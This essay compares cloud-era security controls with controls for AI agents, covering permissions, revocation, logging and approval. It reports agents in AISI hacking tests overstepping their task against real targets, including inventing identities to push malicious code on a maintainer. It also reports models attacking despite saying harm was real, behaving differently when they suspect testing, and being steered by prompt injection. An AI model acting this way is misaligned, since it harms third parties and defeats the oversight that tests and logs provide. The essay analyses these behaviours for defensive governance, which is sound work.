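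Zero Energy did not survive its first use. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke in on every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
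|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The Institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The conditions favoured the models. The Institute had switched off their safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the Institute intended. A customer using the public version would not get the same results, and a company with alert security staff might have caught them. These conditions don't explain why the models performed differently, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same network and made no progress.

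Someone writing rules in the summer of 2026 could have assumed, on good evidence, that AI models could not break into a hardened network unaided. By November that assumption was false. Cloud computing has no obvious parallel. Its new products gave customers more to configure and more to get wrong, but rented servers did not gain expert hacking skills from one quarter to the next.

A company also can't escape the change by avoiding security products. According to The Decoder, the Institute sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. A firm that upgrades its office agent to get better spreadsheets may also get an agent that is better at hacking, limited by whatever safeguards the supplier has added.

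In the tests, GPT-6.2 Astra worked for a median of 15.4 hours without human help, while in January very few of the stretches in Anthropic's records lasted even 45 minutes. The two measurements involve different models and tasks, so the ratio means little, but the difference fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that use lags behind capability. It also means that users could let agents run much longer without a better model, just by no longer checking on them.

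### Choices that depend on pace

A company does not need to forecast how fast agents will spread to decide that someone must be responsible for each agent, that agents should keep records of what they do, or that contracts should specify who pays for an agent's mistakes. These rules are worth having however many agents the company uses and however soon it adopts them. The Institute's April advice to install security updates, control access and keep logs would also have been sensible in 2010.

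How a company finds its agents depends on how quickly they spread. A team that expects a dozen agents can keep a list by hand. If every department will have them within a year, the team needs software to find them and probably needs to offer an approved agent before it finishes its policy. About 41% of American firms with 250 or more employees reported using AI by October 2026, according to Willison's calculation from Census data, so many large firms can no longer write the rules before adoption begins.

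The pace of model releases matters most for approvals. If a company tests an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol and approves it for a year, the supplier may move the agent to a later model with abilities the test never covered. Annual reviews suited enterprise software, which changed when the customer installed an upgrade. Agents are better retested when the model changes than on a fixed schedule. When public bodies write standards, a requirement based on what today's models cannot do may be obsolete before it takes effect, while a requirement that operators be able to stop an agent and trace its actions should last much longer.

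Deadlines for fixing security flaws depend on how quickly attackers adopt AI, which has little to do with how quickly the company does. Slow diffusion among companies doesn't protect a firm that has never bought an agent, because it still has to defend its network against attackers who use them. A typical successful run costs $168, so an attacker who obtained a model like GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards would not need a large budget.

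The pace at which agents spread matters for decisions about jobs and organisation. If nine in ten firms have seen no effect on employment or productivity, a company that dismisses staff now because it expects agents to do their work soon is acting against the best available evidence. It can usually wait, and hire or retrain staff based on the results in its own departments.

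## Which controls carry over from cloud and mobile to agents

A company can put off decisions about jobs until it has results, but an agent that can read email needs controls from its first day. Most of the available controls come from the cloud and smartphone era. Each worked because a certain condition held, such as the supplier keeping records or the program doing the same thing every time. By the causal test, a control carries over if that condition also holds for agents.

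### Finding agents and offering an approved route

Companies found unapproved cloud accounts largely through records kept for other purposes, such as supplier bills, expense claims for card payments, and network logs of staff connecting to known services. Phones were easier to find because an employee who wanted company email had to connect to the company's mail server, which the IT department could set to refuse any phone it had not enrolled.

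An agent that a company rents from a large supplier leaves similar records, but one that an employee writes at home may leave very few. Canale and Soulis's detectors confused such home-written agents with ordinary programs. The phone precedent suggests making registration a condition of access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend keeping a trusted registry of agents, regularly checking it against the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent or cryptographic key not in it. A company can then keep an unknown agent out of the accounts system without finding it first.

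The weak point is an agent that runs under an employee's own login, because the system can't distinguish it from the employee. A manually updated registry may also be out of date within minutes, because agents can start sub-agents during a task. The agencies report no trial of the registry, so the case for it rests on its design.

With cloud and mobile, companies gave staff approved options, such as a company cloud account with the security settings already in place or a catalogue of permitted phone apps. Staff moved away from unapproved tools when the approved option was quicker, and that should hold for agents too. But approval relied on a product staying much the same afterwards. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 agent products and found that 15 accept at least some add-ons from outside developers. An approved agent can therefore acquire an unapproved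 tool, and a tool can start sending data somewhere new without changing its name.

Apple dealt with a similar problem by reviewing phone apps and their updates before they reached its store. The agencies' equivalent is a list of permitted tools and versions that the company regularly rechecks. This could work well, but Apple reviewed apps for every iPhone owner, while most companies would have to review their agents' tools themselves.

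### Accounts and identity

In the cloud, one company login could give an employee access to many services, so the company could cut off a departing employee from all of them by closing that login. Programs had their own accounts. Both arrangements relied on each account standing for one person or for one program with a known job.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that an agent acting for someone should have its own identity and should act only under authority that the user has delegated to it. The system then checks both at each request. If the agent borrows the user's login, nobody can easily tell afterwards whether the agent or the user deleted a file.

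The usual way to let one program act for a user is OAuth, the standard behind the permission screens that appear when an app requests access to a person's calendar. A user who agrees gives the app a token, which records what the app may do and for how long. Ibrahim and Li object that a token's contents stay fixed, while an agent may need to do something nobody listed. Chains of agents are also awkward because they need several tokens nested inside one another, as when a developer's coding agent asks a ticketing agent to file a report.

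Ibrahim and Li propose rules that the system checks at each request. An agent might be allowed to edit proposals but not budgets, or to read a mailbox only from inside the company network. Authority must narrow as it passes from one agent to the next. The new rules add to the company's existing ones and leave them unchanged. They support the design with formal proofs and with measurements of how much it slows down access checks in large artificial examples. Neither shows how much misuse the design would prevent in a working company.

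Account controls carry over fairly well to agents. A company can give each agent its own account and keys in the directory it already uses, and replace long-lasting keys with ones that expire when the job ends. Attackers who steal a long-lasting key can keep using it, as they did with old passwords to Snowflake customers' accounts.

### Least privilege when the agent picks the plan

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in 1975. Cloud administrators could apply it by watching a program for a few weeks, seeing which permissions it used and removing the rest. Capital One, for example, could have used this method to narrow the role that its intruder exploited. The method worked because a program's code determined what it did. A program that makes thumbnails of product photos reads one folder, writes to another and does nothing else.

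An agent has no such fixed list. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a November survey of research on the subject, give the example of an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records and, after a review, send it to a named recipient. The work can cross four boundaries:

1. **Reading the records.** The assistant needs access to the approved records.
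2. **Analysing them.** It can do this on the company's own systems or use an outside service. The outside service receives the records, and permission to read them doesn't include permission to pass them on.
3. **Having the draft reviewed.** If another agent does the review, the assistant needs authority to share the draft with it.
4. **Sending the report.** The content, the recipient and the approval must all match what the user agreed to.

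An administrator who sets permissions in advance doesn't know whether the assistant will analyse the records with local software or send them outside the company. Allowing both is too broad because records may leave the company unnecessarily, but allowing only local analysis is too narrow if the local software can't do the job.

The cloud method of removing unused permissions doesn't solve this. Suppose the assistant collects more records than it needs and sends them all to the outside service. An administrator who later looks for unused permissions will find none, because the assistant used every one, even though a different plan would have produced an equally good report with less access.

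Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that least privilege begins with the choice of plan. The agent should look for a plan π that satisfies

π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

Here Π_q(g) is the set of plans that achieve goal g to at least quality q, A(π) is the set of permissions plan π needs, and G is the set of permissions the user has granted. Suppose G covers reading the approved records, sharing the draft with the reviewer and emailing the recipient. The local plan needs only permissions in G, but the plan that uses the outside service also needs permission to upload. If every plan needs a permission outside G, the agent can ask for a specific additional permission, offer a lesser result or ask the user what they want.

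The rule is hard to apply. Someone has to decide what counts as good enough. Two plans may also be impossible to rank, as when one uses sensitive files inside the company and the other shares less sensitive ones outside it. And an agent may need some access just to find out which plans exist, so Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising limited exploration first.

A second difficulty is that harmless steps can add up to a harmful sequence. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, point out that reading a customer database is harmless, but reading it and then emailing someone outside the company may be a leak. Ordinary access control checks only which agent is acting and what type of action it proposes. It can stop the leak by banning one of the two steps altogether, but it can't ban only the combination.

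Kaptein and colleagues would base the decision on four things: the agent, the path it has taken so far, the exact action it proposes next, and a shared record of what other agents have done. One of their rules scores an outgoing message by the most sensitive data the agent has read. If the scale runs to 5 and the agent has read something rated 4, any message to an outsider scores 4/5. The system keeps a short running record of facts such as the highest rating so far and whether a person has given approval, so it doesn't have to reread the whole path each time.

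The shared record matters even when each agent keeps to its own permissions. In a bank, one agent may work for the advisers on a confidential deal and another for the traders, who must not learn of it. If the first agent hands a task to the second, they can breach the information barrier between advisers and traders even though neither agent broke a rule on its own.

To combine several rules, Kaptein and colleagues calculate 1 − ∏(1 − π_j), where π_j is the score from rule j. Scores of 0.8 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9. They call the result the probability that the action breaks at least one rule, but that is correct only if the rules are independent, and a sensitivity rating isn't a measured probability. They list calibration as an open problem and report no experiments, so the value of the scores is untested. Their argument that some rules must take account of history is sound.

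Permissions can also lose detail before they reach the system that enforces them. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user agrees that one summary may go to Alice. The company's policy records this correctly, but the assistant's credential gives it general permission to send mail. The mail service finds the credential valid and would deliver anything to anyone.

Limits on total purchases can fail in a similar way. An agent allowed to buy one item may delegate the job to two others, each allowed to buy one, and end up with two. Engineers already know how to prevent duplicate orders by reserving the allowance before anyone spends it and labelling each request so that the seller recognises a repeat. But the label works only if the second attempt is the same request, and an agent that gets no reply may split the order or use a different tool.

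Researchers have built mechanisms for most of these problems, but few have studied those mechanisms in operation. Chen and colleagues reviewed 50 papers, including 11 about attacks, 12 about defences and only 2 about operations. They found the research weakest on controls for systems in use and on withdrawing permissions. Least privilege therefore remains a sound aim for agents, but the method that made it practical in the cloud does not carry over.

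### Prompt injection

An agent's permissions matter more because outsiders can influence how it uses them. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts instructions in text that an AI model reads as data, and the model follows them. An assistant that summarises email might read a message containing an instruction to forward the user's other emails, and forward them.

Older software mostly kept instructions and data apart. A mail program, for example, displays a message without carrying out what it says. Where programs did mix the two, engineers could usually separate them. Some websites once let visitors slip commands into a database through a form. Engineers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that it would treat the text only as data.

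A language model receives the user's request, the company's rules and the email as one stream of words, and responds to what they mean. Developers can train it to give priority to the user, which reduces mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. Chen and colleagues report that coordinated audits between April and September 2025 found exploitable weaknesses in major coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

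Prompt injection weakens several controls at once. Someone who misleads an agent can use every permission it holds, and the log looks normal, as in the agencies' purchasing example. Tight permissions limit the damage, so least privilege is more important for agents than for ordinary software, but it is also harder to apply.

Engineers can restore some of the old separation by building controls around the model. Zhou and Zhang describe CaMeL, a design that keeps planning apart from the processing of untrusted data and checks where each value came from before a tool runs. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, who designed CaMeL, reported in 2025 that it completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. That is a modest drop, but a company would have to rebuild its agents to adopt the design.

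The separation also has to cover who may decide what. If a user allows an agent to send a report to a partner's contact, the agent can get the contact's name, Alice, from a trusted directory. If a document contains a request to send Bob a copy, that would need a wider permission, which only the user or an appointed approver can grant. A filter that removes irrelevant text would not catch this request because, like the directory entry, it is relevant to the task.

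### Certification before use

Cloud suppliers earned trust partly through certificates. Under FedRAMP, the American government's approval programme, assessors examine a service and many agencies can then rely on the result. That works if the service behaves in use as it did under examination. Frequent model releases make that consistency doubtful for agents, and the agencies add that agent tests can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions.

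AI models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. The agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, which would make a certificate a poor guide to what they do afterwards.

The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic used tools for reading a model's internal states on the transcripts of its behavioural audits. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, the readings linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about how far, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. A certifier would know that the results may be too favourable but not by how much.

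In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution during them. European regulators later added measurements on the road. The equivalent for agents is to keep checking them in ordinary use. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so penalties for cheating would do less to prevent the problem.

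### What agents did in the 2026 tests

On 28 July 2026 AISI discovered that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the test consisted of 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks, and agents took 19 actions outside the task in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

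In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The test conditions made such behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. Errors in some instructions also led agents to believe they couldn't succeed within the rules, but agents overstepped in some runs with correct instructions too. AISI warns that it can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, so the one-in-five figure doesn't show how often an office assistant would behave this way.

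AISI then replayed the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but other companies' models showed similar results. Companies often vet cloud suppliers with security questionnaires, but an agent's correct answer about a rule is poor evidence that it will follow the rule.

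Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three of the company's own incidents, in which Claude models, again running without their hacking safeguards, gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but an error in an outside company's test environment had connected them to the internet.

Later models have not always behaved better. AISI reported in September that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorization more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

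### Shared responsibility

Cloud suppliers and customers divided responsibility for security according to who controlled what. The supplier secured the buildings, machines and underlying software, and the customer secured its data, accounts and settings. After most failures, people could tell which of them was at fault. In the Capital One and Snowflake breaches, for example, the fault was on the customer's side.

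The cloud's division of security duties between supplier and customer still works for the parts of an agent that resemble a cloud service. The supplier can protect its servers, and the customer can protect its keys and limit what the agent can reach. The division works badly for the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent pays a false invoice because of an instruction hidden in the file. The model's developer could have trained the model better, the customer could have required approval, and the maker of the invoice tool could have screened the file. The customer can't repair the model, and the developer may never see which permissions the customer gave the agent.

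The agencies describe a similar difficulty in a hypothetical case where several agents jointly approve a payment and nobody can establish which component caused the error. They advise organisations to define in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. A contract can specify who pays even if the cause remains unclear, but cloud contracts are a poor template because they assign responsibility by component.

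### Remote revocation

An IT department could erase a lost phone remotely, and a cloud administrator could close an account. Both controls worked because cutting off access in one place removed most of the danger. Neither could retrieve an email a thief had already copied, so some of the limits of revocation predate agents.

Zhou and Zhang show that the effect of revoking an agent's access depends on how far its work has gone. Revocation stops the agent from reading more data, but the agent may already hold copies. It doesn't cancel an order the agent has placed with another company or recall a report that has arrived. If a request timed out, the user may not know whether it went through. Sub-agents may keep working unless the system ties their authority to the original grant.

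In AISI's incident, an old control worked well after the alert, when the team ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. But the agents' actions had begun three days earlier, and AISI needed help from GitHub, which hosted the software project, to remove what the agents had left there.

### Logs

Cloud providers can log which account did what and when, and investigators can usually reconstruct an intrusion from those logs. This depends on the account identifying who was behind an action and on misuse looking different from normal work. Both conditions may fail when someone else is influencing an agent. An agent's log also has to include what it read before it acted, since the explanation may be in a document rather than in the action.

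The agencies warn that such logs are long, repetitive and loosely structured, and that some tools work outside the area a company monitors. Kaptein and colleagues suggest storing the rule engine's inputs and decision at each step, so that an auditor can repeat the calculation. An agent's own account of its reasoning is less dependable. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that the invalid justifications they found could make monitoring harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on pre-release tests, that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

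AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems, but only after agents had been acting outside the task for days. Logs carry over as a tool for investigation, but a company has to keep them where the agent can't alter them. To prevent harm, it also needs checks that run while the agent works.

### Human approval

Companies have long required a second person to approve large payments or changes to important systems. Approval works when requests are few, the approver understands them and refusal is a real option. Without these conditions, people can approve requests without paying attention to them, as happened on phones. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of the people they studied paid attention to the permissions screen when installing an Android app.

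Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Kaptein and colleagues expect the same with agents, since many agents can produce more requests than people can properly review. They add that an approver judges one proposed action, while the violation may lie in the steps that led to it. In Anthropic's records of its coding agent, experienced users skipped approval more often than new ones, which suggests that people also supervise agents less as they become familiar with them.

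The maintainer's rejection of the malicious code in July is good evidence that human review can work under better conditions. The maintainer had only one proposal to judge, knew the project and could say no. The agencies would require human approval only for actions that do serious damage or are hard to reverse, such as deleting records, and would have the system's designers, never the agent, decide which actions qualify. Zhou and Zhang would also let one approval cover a group of related steps, as long as each step stays within what the user agreed to.

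### Old principles and new mechanisms

Defenders of the cloud comparison can accept nearly all of this and reply that the new mechanisms apply old principles. Ibrahim and Li's rules for agents are a form of least privilege, and they reuse a company's existing permissions. Even the idea that a permission should depend on past actions is old. In 1989 David Brewer and Michael Nash published a formal rule for consultants, under which anyone who had read one client's files could not read those of its competitors. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes AISI made after the July incident, all of which a security engineer in 2010 would have recognised: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring while a test runs, and a reassessment of how it designs tests.

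The reply is correct about principles, but companies usually cite the cloud to make the stronger claim that familiar controls brought order to it and will do the same for agents. That claim is about mechanisms, so it depends on whether the conditions that made each control work in the cloud also hold for agents.

| Control | What made it work for cloud or phones | Does the condition hold for agents? |
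|---|---|---|
| Finding what is in use | Bills, network records, enrolment for email | For rented agents, and for others if access requires registration |
| Approved route | The official option was quick and the product stayed much the same | The first can hold, but tools and models change |
| Accounts and identity | One account stood for one person or program | Yes, if each agent has its own account |
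| Least privilege | Code fixed what a program would do | No, because the agent chooses its plan |
| Shared responsibility | Faults fell on one side of a clear line | For servers and keys, but not for behaviour |
| Certification | A service behaved in use as it did under examination | Doubtful |
| Remote revocation | Ending access ended most of the danger | Partly, since finished actions remain |
| Logs | The account showed who was behind an action | Partly, since the cause may be in something the agent read |
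| Human approval | Requests were few and easy to understand | Only for a small number of important actions |

The controls that carry over best are those that a computer enforces outside the model, such as accounts, registration and limits on network access. They work regardless of what the agent has read or whether it suspects it is being tested. Controls that relied on software being predictable carry over worst. For those, the cloud provides only a goal, and a company that cites it needs evidence from agents that the new mechanism achieves that goal.

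The history of cloud computing also gives some reason to expect better mechanisms for agents. Companies had protected their own data centres with a firewall around the network, which did little for data on someone else's machines. Amazon made its permission system generally available five years after its first cloud services, and companies learned to manage access by account. But engineers in 2006 already knew how to write software that enforced a list of permissions. No one yet knows how to make a language model reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from those that merely appear in text it processes, or how to be sure of a test result when the model detects signs that it is being tested.
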